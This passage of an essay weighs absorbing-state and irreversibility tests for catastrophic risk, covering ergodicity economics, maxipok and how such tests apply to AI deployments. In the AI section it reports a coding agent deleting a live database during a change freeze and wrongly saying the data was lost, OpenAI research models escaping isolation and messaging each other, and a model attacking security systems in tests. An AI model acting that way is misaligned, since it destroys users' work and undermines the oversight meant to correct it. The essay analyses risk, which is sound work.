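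The penalty would rule out Cowen's button. But it also makes all gambles with a chance of total loss tie for last place, whether that chance is one in a million or 99%. Infinite harm caused the same problem in the ruin argument.

Removing the zero doesn't solve the problem. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) describes two processes that change a fortune of $10,000 over three rounds. Process A divides the fortune by a thousand in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. In each round, process B has a 99.99% chance of multiplying the fortune by ten and a 0.01% chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. Process B therefore has a 99.97% chance of producing $10 million. But the base-10 logarithm of the fortune changes by an average of −3 per round under A and about −19 under B, so A has the higher growth rate.

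A defender of the growth criterion could reply that three rounds are not a long run. Someone who stayed with process B for tens of thousands of rounds would very probably lose almost everything. Peters and Gell-Mann also say that most gambles affect what people can do afterwards: "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again." They therefore consider one-off bets unusual, such as a coin toss after which the player drops dead, and say they did not develop their methods for such cases.

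This reply defends the criterion only by limiting where it applies. Doctor and colleagues show how to construct a similar example for any finite number of rounds by making the disaster rarer and more severe. Therefore, no fixed number of rounds is large enough to make the growth rate a safe guide in every case.

An economist can give rare disasters extra weight without making the penalty infinite. In *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, Quiggin recalls a theory he proposed in 1982, which weights each outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. For example, someone might treat a 0.1% chance of the worst outcome as if it were 1%, and still prefer it to a 10% chance. Quiggin's reasoning resembles the first step of the ruin argument, which concerns repeated small risks.

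### The dispute with economists

Peters argues that economists have mistakenly assumed ergodicity. Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions, including those for a choice that one person makes only once. The average can be a value that nobody receives, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5. The classic arguments for the theory, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, rest on conditions for consistent preferences and don't involve parallel universes.

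Peters (2020) answered the criticism in *Nature Physics*, which had published it. Peters and Adamou later argued that an expected value is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen, so there is no prior reason for it to matter to the person choosing. They added that someone who maximises expected utility can be virtually certain to lose utility over time. This is true of a player who values money in direct proportion to its amount and keeps accepting the coin toss, but that player willingly accepts a near-certain loss for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. A player with logarithmic utility would refuse the full stake from the start, so the example is an objection to one utility function, not to expected utility theory as a whole.

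Peters and Adamou also defend pursuing growth on evolutionary grounds, arguing that people who do so will eventually own more than everyone else. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, asks why everyone should have that aim. A professional gambler may want to maximise the growth of their wealth, but people at a friendly poker game may not. Rao also objects to judging a single bet as if the player would repeat it forever and reinvest everything. Peters presents his approach as a way to avoid loose appeals to psychology, but Rao points out that assuming people want growth is itself a psychological assumption.

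Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory in a standard investment problem. An investor divides their money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. To maximise growth, the investor should put a fraction (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. In a common version of expected utility theory, the fraction is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The two fractions are equal only when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility).

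If the risky asset returns five percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, every investor following the growth criterion would put 125% of their wealth into it, which means borrowing. An investor with relative risk aversion γ = 3 would put in about 42%. It is hard to see why a cautious investor should borrow just because this maximises growth over an indefinitely long period.

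Toda then considers someone who earns, spends and saves in youth, middle age and retirement. Economists can calculate an optimal plan for any given set of preferences, but Toda finds no corresponding answer in ergodicity economics. Doctor and colleagues similarly argue that people don't just want to be rich when they die, and may sensibly spend more while raising children. This is a serious gap, but "pseudoscience" seems too strong. Toda accepts that the investment rule is testable, and a theory can be narrow without being unfalsifiable.

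In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that such approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) answer that Ford and Kay wrongly take the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They say that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and that laboratory experiments can distinguish its predictions from those of expected utility theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay respond that Hulme and colleagues misread their paper and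 did not answer their criticism.

Part of the disagreement is about the role of the infinite limit. Peters and Adamou formally define one process as better than another if it is almost certain to leave the person richer after a sufficiently long time. The randomness disappears only in the limit, so Hulme and colleagues are right that a growth-maximiser still faces plenty of uncertainty in any actual game. But the criterion ranks options by their outcomes in the limit, and someone with twenty rounds left may care more about the uncertainty than about the limit.

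Ford and Kay also seem right that the two theories are incompatible, even though they sometimes recommend the same choice. Someone who maximises growth will value the same gamble differently depending on whether its gains and losses are fixed sums or proportions of their wealth. Peters and Adamou acknowledge that this looks like an irrational preference reversal in the version of expected utility theory they discuss, where each person has one fixed utility function. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) makes the difference precise by working out which conditions a growth-maximiser's preferences must meet.

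### The Copenhagen experiment

The Copenhagen experiment, which a team including the neurobiologist Oliver Hulme published in 2021, is the best-known test of whether people behave like growth-maximisers, as distinct from whether they should. Doctor and colleagues describe a preliminary version in which each participant played under two sets of rules, starting each with about 1,000 Danish kroner, or $150. In each of 312 rounds, participants chose between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. Under the additive rules, the outcomes added or subtracted a sum of money. Under the multiplicative rules, they multiplied the participant's total by a number above or below 1.

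The researchers then picked ten of the 312 rounds at random, carried out the chosen gambles and paid the participant according to the final result. They kept the result between zero and 4,000 kroner by replacing any sequence that would have gone outside that range.

The growth criterion predicts that people will be roughly neutral towards risk under the additive rules and more cautious under the multiplicative ones, with preferences close to logarithmic utility. The participants became more cautious under the multiplicative rules, as predicted. Since the same people played under both sets of rules, differences in personality between two groups can't explain the change. Peters and Adamou cite this result and a second experimental study as evidence that people's circumstances affect their attitude to risk.

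Doctor and colleagues think the analysis treated each round as a separate choice with its own payout, although participants received money only at the end. They also suggest that greater caution under the multiplicative rules could reflect confusion rather than a pursuit of growth, because repeated multiplication is harder to work out than addition and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they can't assess. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making both sets of gambles equally easy to understand and seeing whether the difference in caution remained.

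The experiment can't settle how people should treat ruin. Under the multiplicative rules, every factor was positive, so no gamble could reduce a participant's wealth to zero. Even if every participant had maximised growth exactly, the result would not show that an infinite penalty for total loss is reasonable.

### A civilisation that runs once

Peters's emphasis on a single history seems especially relevant to humanity, which can't spread its risk across parallel worlds the way an investor spreads money across many companies.

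If two players in the coin toss pool their money and divide it equally after each round, each tossing a separate coin, their long-run loss falls from 5.1% to 0.2% a round. With three players, the loss becomes a gain of 1.6%. A comment on the longtermism essay notes that if societies all make the same bet, they can all lose at once. Independent settlements could protect one another by pooling resources, but only against dangers that don't strike all of them together. Pooling wouldn't help if a single AI system could take control of every settlement.

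The growth criterion also needs a long series of similar gambles, and humanity may go through the transition to very capable AI only once. A growth rate over infinitely many such transitions is of little use in deciding whether to accept the risks of this one.

It is also unclear what a civilisation's "wealth" would be. Suppose it is the number of people alive, and that there are eight billion. Under the growth criterion, a 1% chance of leaving only one survivor would be worth taking if the population otherwise grew by more than about 26%. But if that one person might die too, no amount of growth could justify the gamble. One survivor can't rebuild a population, so humanity would be unable to recover long before the number reached zero. A defender of the criterion could move the infinite penalty to the smallest population able to recover, but would first have to find out how large that is.

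In a comment on the longtermism essay, Ford questions whether running out of anything should be a special case. He imagines a gambler who has an edge over the casino but only a limited amount of cash, so that running out is an absorbing state for that evening. Ford finds it implausible that this situation calls for a different kind of analysis than if the casino took credit cards. The example shows that an absorbing state in a model is not enough to justify abandoning expected utility. It doesn't show that extinction is an ordinary loss, since the gambler can go home and earn more money.

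Using economic output as the measure would create a different problem. If an AI civilisation that had disempowered humanity grew faster than humans ever had, the growth criterion could favour that outcome, which the absorbing-state test is meant to rule out.

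## Lasting losses that the test leaves out

The ruin argument and ergodicity economics both give reasons to fear a state with no exit, but neither shows that the test should draw its line exactly where the chance of exit reaches zero. If the test is meant to protect the value of the future, it should separate outcomes that destroy a great deal of that value from outcomes that destroy much less.

### Almost no way back

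Suppose that civilisation has the same small chance h of dying out every year, and that each good year is worth 1. The expected value of its future is then about 1/h, or a million good years if h is one in a million. Now suppose that it falls into a worthless state, such as a miserable world dictatorship, and that each year it has a chance e of escaping and doing as well as before. Either escape or extinction ends the state, so it lasts about 1/(h + e) years on average. Civilisation loses those years, and as a share of its expected future they come to

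h/(h + e)

| Chance of escape per year | Average time in the state | Share of the future lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 years | 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 990,000 years | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in a thousand | 1,000 years | 0.1% |

A strict absorbing-state test separates the top row from all the others, even though losing 99% of the future is almost as bad as losing all of it and about a thousand times as bad as losing 0.1%. The size of the loss depends on how the chance of escape compares with the hazard, because that determines whether people are likely to escape before they die out. The loss doesn't jump when the chance of escape reaches zero. Tarsney's model of nullifying events has a similar structure, because a difference between two futures lasts only until a later event cancels it.

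Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) make the same point without the formula in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. Their example is a regime much like Greaves's dictatorship, from which escape is unlikely but possible. They too measure the catastrophe by the loss of expected value, because "potential isn't binary".

If the regime later closes the last escape route, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two catastrophes, the takeover and the closure, because each destroys most of the value that was left. Under the strict test, only the closure is irreversible. But if the chance of escape after the takeover was 1%, the takeover did 99 times as much damage as the closure.

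The test can handle a narrow exit if it is based on how likely people are to get out, rather than whether they possibly could. The takeover then matters for the same reason as a recoverable collapse in the four-state world: it makes an absorbing outcome more likely. The outcome to count is extinction before civilisation returns to an acceptable state. Once civilisation has entered the worthless state, the probability of that outcome is h/(h + e), exactly the share of the future lost. Counting extinction alone would miss this loss, because in the model civilisation eventually dies out with or without the dictatorship, and on average at the same date.

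This works only because the state is worthless. If each year in it is worth a fraction w of a good year, the share lost is (1 − w)h/(h + e), but the probability of never getting out doesn't change. A permanent 5% reduction in value is as large a loss as a worthless state that lasts 50,000 years on average. But by most standards, people who have 95% of what they could have had are in an acceptable state, so the test doesn't count their loss, however long it lasts.

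### Maxipok and the world government

Maxipok, Nick Bostrom's best-known rule for improving the long-term future, also leaves out such losses. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that following it can lead to choosing the worse of two options.

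In one thought experiment, advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, despite this permanent loss.

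To see what is wrong with this, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action x with a baseline b, in which people waste whatever time or money they control. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The action changes expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving civilisation better or worse. If a future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the government's existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Overall, the government lowers the future's value by about 4%. This would be what Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, calls "saving the world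 in a way that makes it worse".

The government would be worth having if it removed an extinction risk above 5%, or a smaller risk that lasted long enough. With a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, humanity would have only a 94% chance of surviving them without the government, which is slightly worse than a certain future at 95% of full value. The case therefore depends on people finding a less harmful defence against bioweapons within about five centuries.

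The weak absorbing-state test gives the same result as Maxipok here if a 1% chance of extinction is enough to trigger its override. The strong version allows weighing, but it gives extra weight for irreversibility to extinction and not to the government's permanent harm. If this multiplies the weight of extinction by more than five, the strong version also favours the government.

### Is the future all or nothing?

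Maxipok would be a safe rule if nearly every possible future were either very good or close to worthless, because there would then be no 5% losses to worry about. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. It also requires that no action can move the future out of those two groups. If Dichotomy were true, the absorbing-state test would also identify roughly the right losses, at least once it included near-absorbing states.

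One reason to believe it is that any civilisation above some moral threshold might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi ask why an immortal dictator would improve. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to be persuaded.

In an economic version of the argument, people's selfish wants are limited, so once they are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good would direct most of their extra spending. But some selfish wants are hard to satisfy, as when many people each want to be the richest. People who sincerely want to do good can also be mistaken about what is good, and might spend their wealth on more and more temples to their god.

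Value might instead have a ceiling that most decent futures come close to. A hundred billion free and happy people on a restored Earth sounds about as good as a future needs to be. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that any better future would justify trading this one for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But the ceiling has to be low enough for most futures to approach it and high enough that the present world is not already there. Suffering also seems to have no matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. Bad futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making one less terrible could matter a great deal.

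Finally, the best use of matter and energy might produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. If so, any future that missed it would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this argument.

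Even if it is right, different groups may control different parts of the universe. If those who pursue the best use hold 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. The share could be anything from zero to 100%, and people today might be able to change it slightly. This seems to me their most convincing objection, because it doesn't depend on any view about which use of resources is best.

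They also argue that someone who is unsure whether futures are all-or-nothing or spread out in value should expect a mixture of the two, which includes some futures of intermediate value. They acknowledge that this argument is incomplete if the best futures are much more valuable when Dichotomy is true, since those cases would then dominate the calculation. They reply that there is no agreed way to compare value across moral theories, and that some methods would let ever more extreme theories dominate.

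### Do smaller losses last?

A defender of Maxipok could abandon Dichotomy and argue that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, including those of wars, changes in values and dictatorships. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a different rule, to maximise the chance that the civilisation humans began survives in some form. Preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority under that rule, because the AI systems would continue that civilisation even if they killed every human.

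MacAskill and Assadi also deny that the effects of smaller changes must fade. If AI can preserve a tyrant's values for millions of years, as "AGI and Lock-In" argues, it can preserve a mediocre constitution just as well. Early decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems could last in the same way. They therefore want people to work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. In the model above, a worthless state that lasts a thousand years on average causes a loss of about that size. They suggest, among other things, requiring governments to reauthorise major treaties on digital rights and space resources from time to time, so that a way out already exists if a treaty turns out to be bad.

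The main reply is that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one case where it fails does not refute it. A rule of thumb should be judged by how often it leads to good choices, compared with other rules that people might actually follow. Rival governments might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should last. Maxipok also works tolerably well if Dichotomy is weakened to the assumption that *most* lasting changes for the worse are drastic. The world government case is consistent with this weaker assumption, because it shows only that exceptions are possible.

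This defence works well for Maxipok but less well for the absorbing-state test. People can set aside a rule of thumb when working through a particular case shows that it gives the wrong answer, but the weak version of the test is supposed to override that kind of calculation.

### Good states that nobody leaves

An absorbing state can also be good. In the four-state world, the secure state is as absorbing as the ruined one, and ruin is certain unless the world enters the secure state. A rule against entering any absorbing state would therefore guarantee ruin, which it was meant to prevent.

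The formula also covers good states, where permanence increases the gain just as it increases the loss from bad ones. If each year in a new state is worth 20% more than an ordinary good year, w is 1.2 and the loss becomes a gain. The gain is 20% of the expected future if nobody ever leaves the state, but only 0.02% if the yearly chance of leaving is one in a thousand.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future an existential eucatastrophe. The origin of life was probably one, and an escape from a near-permanent tyranny would be another. Greaves points out that seeking such events and avoiding catastrophes can amount to the same thing. Suppose the future will be far better if some event happens than if it doesn't, and neither outcome is close to certain. Making the event more likely then both reduces the risk of catastrophe and increases the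 chance of a eucatastrophe.

The online essay *Beyond Maxipok* proposes aiming for good reflective governance, a good state that, like extinction, the world would be unlikely to leave. It argues that a nearly ideal future requires too many correct decisions to come about by luck, so it must come from a process that makes good decisions systematically. Those decisions would include trying to pass control to successors at least as good at deciding, so a world governed this way would probably stay that way.

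It also warns against trying to set up such a process soon, because nobody knows what it would need. An AI system devoted to making paperclips might also reflect carefully and protect its control of the future without arriving at anything valuable. For now, the essay recommends more general improvements, such as a stronger commitment across society to truth-seeking and cooperation. It is more sceptical than MacAskill and Assadi about locking in anything else, since most stable arrangements might prevent people from reconsidering later.

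The fact that a state is absorbing is therefore a reason to judge more carefully whether it is good, since nobody can leave it if they later change their minds, but not by itself a reason to avoid it.

### Time and cost as rival lines

Climate scientists often define irreversibility by how long recovery takes instead. *AR6 SYR Annex I*, a glossary from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if recovery through natural processes "takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest".

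The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) quotes an earlier definition from the panel's Fifth Assessment Report, which compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state. By that standard, a forest that burns in a week and takes eighty years to grow back has suffered irreversible damage. If loggers had thinned it over a century and it took the same eighty years to recover, the damage would have been reversible. Under the newer definition, the answer depends on the timescale considered, so the fire damage is irreversible over a ten-year timber plan but reversible over five centuries.

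Both versions count only natural recovery. If carbon dioxide would stay in the air for thousands of years, the resulting warming counts as irreversible on a scale of centuries, even if people could build machines to remove the gas. This approach is useful for showing what will happen if nobody repairs the damage, but it works poorly for a dictatorship, because ending one depends on what people do. The glossary also uses "lock-in" more loosely than MacAskill and Assadi, for any situation in which past developments determine or constrain later ones. A city built around cars would qualify, though it could change within decades.

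Another option is to call an outcome irreversible if undoing it would cost more than a set amount. This accounts for deliberate repair. The table compares the strict absorbing-state test with a 1,000-year horizon and a $1 trillion limit, again using an extinction hazard of one in a million per year. Uprisings are treated as natural processes, and the assumption is that no amount of money could end either regime or the world government.

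| Outcome | Share of the future lost | Absorbing-state test | 1,000-year horizon | $1 trillion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 100% | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Worthless regime, escape chance 1 in 100 million a year | 99% | Reversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| World government that makes every year 5% worse | 5% | Not counted | Irreversible | Irreversible |
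| Worthless regime, escape chance 1 in 500 a year | 0.05% | Reversible | Reversible | Irreversible |
| River poisoned for 5,000 years unless someone spends $100 billion | Tiny | Reversible | Irreversible | Reversible |

None of these criteria sorts cases by the share of value lost. Under the absorbing-state test, a regime that destroys 99% of the future does not count as irreversible. It does count under the time horizon, but so does the river. The cost limit excludes the river but includes a regime that destroys 0.05% of the future.

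The rival definitions also require someone to choose a threshold. It is hard to justify calling a loss irreversible if recovery takes 1,100 years but not if it takes 900. A cost limit could avoid a fixed sum by counting an outcome as irreversible whenever undoing it would cost more than it was worth. But a cheap cup would then be irreversibly broken whenever the repair cost more than the cup, and the triviality objection would apply again.

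The absorbing-state test seems to have an advantage here, because the difference between no chance of recovery and some chance is a difference in kind and needs no threshold. It keeps that advantage only if it excludes near-absorbing states, and then it may exclude everything. If a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity, as Greaves suggests, even extinction is not absorbing. A defender could ignore exits below some probability, but that requires choosing a threshold. For example, ignoring yearly chances of escape below one in a million amounts to requiring an average wait for escape of more than a million years, which is the time-horizon definition with a very long horizon. The test also needs a cut-off for how good a state must be to count as acceptable, and the world government case depends on where that cut-off lies.

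A less arbitrary choice, based on the formula, would be to treat a worthless state as absorbing when people in it are more likely to die out than to escape. This happens when e is smaller than h, so the state destroys more than half of the expected future. But nobody knows h. A regime with a one in 100,000 chance of ending each year would destroy 9% of the future if h were one in a million, but 99% if h were the one in 1,000 that the Stern Review assumed.

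Greaves accepts a vague threshold for how much expected value a catastrophe must destroy, on the grounds that the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague. A vague threshold is reasonable for a term that helps people decide what to study, but it causes more trouble in the weak absorbing-state test, where two almost identical losses can fall on opposite sides of the threshold and only one of them can rule out an action.

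There is still one reason to treat a zero chance of escape differently. People in a bad state can try to improve their chances. With a hazard of one in a million, raising the yearly chance of escape from one in 100 million to one in a million would cut the expected loss from 99% to 50%. After human extinction, nobody is left to try. This supports drawing the line between states where someone can work on a way out and states where nobody can. Most collapses with survivors would fall on the recoverable side. A dictatorship with perfect surveillance might belong with extinction, even if it had some small chance of falling by accident.

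## What the test says about a single AI deployment

Applying the absorbing-state test to an AI deployment means finding an outcome with no recovery path, identifying who would be unable to recover, and tracing how the deployment could lead there. The answers differ greatly between a company that puts a chatbot on its help page and a laboratory that lets an unreleased model do its research.

### Chatbots, coding agents and companions

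A customer-service chatbot mostly makes mistakes that somebody can correct. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounted fares after a death in the family. The airline refused to give him the discount, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. But if a gas company's chatbot tells someone who smells gas to wait until Monday, that person may die, which is an absorbing outcome for them. It is much harder to imagine how a customer-service chatbot could cause human extinction. It would have to start a chain of accidents like the one that followed the wrong turn in Sarajevo, and nobody could know in advance whether deploying the chatbot made such a chain more or less likely.

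A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, can do more damage because it acts directly on a company's systems. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, reported that an agent made by the company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. For a while he had good reason to think the loss was permanent, even though the data was recoverable all along.

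Whether such a deletion is absorbing depends mainly on the backups. If a company keeps two, each with an independent 1% chance of failing when needed, it loses its data for good in one deletion out of 10,000. If the agent's password also gives access to the backups, a single mistaken command may delete the data and both backups. The company might then go bankrupt, which would be absorbing for the company, though its staff could find other jobs and its customers other suppliers. An agent that can only access one company's records has no obvious way to threaten humanity.

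The nearest absorbing outcome for a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, is a user's suicide. Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI in 2024, alleging that her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer's attachment to one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. Other harms are easier to recover from. A teenager who becomes dependent on an app can usually stop using it and make friends, but can't get back the years they spent on it.

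The test's result can depend on whose ruin it counts, even before anyone estimates a probability. Suppose ten million teenagers use an app that raises each one's yearly risk of suicide by one in a million. The app causes ten deaths a year on average. Each death is an absorbing state for the person who dies, but none brings humanity closer to extinction, so a test that counts only humanity's ruin gives no reason to change the app. A test that counts every person's death must also cover cars, ladders and most medicines, and it gives no simple answer about the app, which might prevent twelve other suicides a year by keeping lonely teenagers company.

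### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't get them all back, so public release is about as absorbing as any real state. But it isn't ruin, and for most models it is harmless or useful, so anyone applying the test has to consider what the release leads to.

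Someone could train the published model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then use its help to make and release a pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, lists releasing the weights among the changes that can require a new assessment. It also calls for testers who expect the weights to become public to retrain the model as an attacker might. A developer that keeps the weights private can train the model to refuse, monitor its users and restrict access to people it trusts. Publishing the weights ends the monitoring and the restrictions, and gives everyone unlimited time to remove the refusals.

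At the framework's highest level of biological capability, a model could help experts create a new pathogen that might kill millions of people, with few defences available. Humanity would very probably recover even from that. An argument that the publication meets the absorbing-state test therefore needs a further step, such as a pathogen that kills everyone or a collapse from which survivors cannot rebuild.

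Publishing a model's weights is permanent, which makes any ruin that could follow harder to prevent. A developer that finds a new danger in a model only it can run can withdraw the model, but if the weights are public, it can only warn people and help them prepare. A defender of the test can therefore say that publication raises the probability of ruin without treating publication itself as the irreversible harm.

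### An unreleased model that does AI research

The most direct route to permanent disempowerment starts when a laboratory uses its own unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. If the model's aims differ from its developers', it might pass those aims to its successor or weaken the systems that monitor it. Each new model could then work faster than the staff can check, until humans can no longer correct the models or shut them down.

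In OpenAI's framework, this danger becomes critical when a model can fully automate AI research. One sign would be the company making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI describes the risk as "potentially irremediable". It has also cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that possible recursive self-improvement calls for "extreme caution".

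Less serious failures of control have already happened. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke out of its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left each other messages in an internal software store. On 20 September, another agent reached an outside chatbot through a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since added a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

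Neither incident was absorbing, since OpenAI stopped the models and changed its systems. The incidents make a worse failure more plausible, because the models found ways out that the company had not closed. They are also evidence that people could still notice and correct such failures in 2026.

Models that OpenAI's staff use for everyday work have more freedom. According to 日本時事新聞, they can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI calls the move to this stage a major change in risk. Internal use can also reveal problems while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff resume. Caution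 should therefore cover how a laboratory uses a model internally as well as whether it does so.

Permanent disempowerment would affect everyone, but the laboratory's staff might be the only people able to see it coming. New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI that takes effect in January 2027, partly addresses this problem. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it will require large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to a state office, normally every three months.

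### How likely must ruin be?

All five decisions could conceivably lead to the ruin of humanity. Whether the test forbids them depends on how likely ruin must be for a decision to fail, and the definition of an absorbing state doesn't set that threshold. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Decision | Chance of human ruin | Verdict if ruin must be likely | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in a million | Verdict if any chance is enough |
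|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | 1 in a trillion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Coding agent | 1 in 100 billion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Companion app | 1 in 10 billion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Publishing weights | 1 in 100,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Internal AI research | 1 in 1,000 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

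If "likely" means more likely than not, the test allows everything in the table, and would also allow a project with a 40% chance of ending humanity. Hardly anyone would accept this. The passenger in Häggström's taxi refuses to take even a 1% risk with four lives.

If any chance of ruin is enough to fail the test, even the chatbot fails. Replacing it with people who answer the telephone would fail too, because a telephone call could also start a fatal chain of events.

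A limit between these extremes gives more sensible results, but those results then depend mostly on the limit chosen. Lowering it from one in 10,000 to one in a million changes the verdict on publishing weights, even with the same pathogens, prospects for recovery and model. The idea of an absorbing state still helps specify which outcome to estimate, but it doesn't determine what probability of that outcome is acceptable.

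The risk estimates matter at least as much as the limit. Two well-informed people could put the risk from one laboratory's internal research at one in 100,000 and one in ten, a 10,000-fold difference, and testing can't easily settle who is right. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models very hard hacking tasks along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without the usual safeguards. The newer Astra never tried. That is a large improvement, but if a model makes no attempt in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of attempts is below about 3/n. After a thousand such tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. It would take about three million to show that the rate was below one in a million, and even then the model might behave differently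 outside the tests. Ruin would also require further steps after an attempt, and nobody can measure the chance of those steps by repeating them.

Whoever sets a limit also has to specify what the deployment is compared with. Suppose publishing a model adds a one in 100,000 chance that somebody uses it to end humanity with a pathogen, but also helps defenders enough to remove a two in 100,000 chance that somebody does so with another model. Publication then makes ruin less likely, yet a limit of one in a million on the risk from the published model alone would forbid it.

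Limiting the net change in risk seems better, but it gives developers a reason to justify their own risks by citing each other's. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would restrain one company, but they wouldn't return the danger to its level before the rival acted.

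### What OpenAI tracks

In practice, companies and legislatures use harm thresholds far below the ruin of humanity. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets five criteria for the risks that the company tracks most closely:

- It must be possible to identify a plausible route by which AI could cause the harm.
- OpenAI must be able to measure the capabilities involved.
- The harm must be severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
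- It must be new, in the sense that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools.
- It must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

The last criterion resembles the absorbing-state test but is much broader, because it joins two conditions with "or". A harm qualifies if people feel it immediately, even if they can repair it. For example, a cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage in a day would qualify even if the victims recovered within two years. A slower harm qualifies if it is inevitable because no feasible measures can remedy it. This second condition is closer to a medical dead-end, where no treatment can save the patient. Requiring that no remedy be feasible is again looser than requiring that none be possible, and it makes the answer depend on what people can afford and organise.

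In the same revision OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company did not specify which criteria they failed, but it referred to its definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. A gradual change in public opinion might fail the last criterion, but it would also be hard to measure, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI considers such harms reversible. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists OpenAI's other ways of dealing with persuasion, including rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

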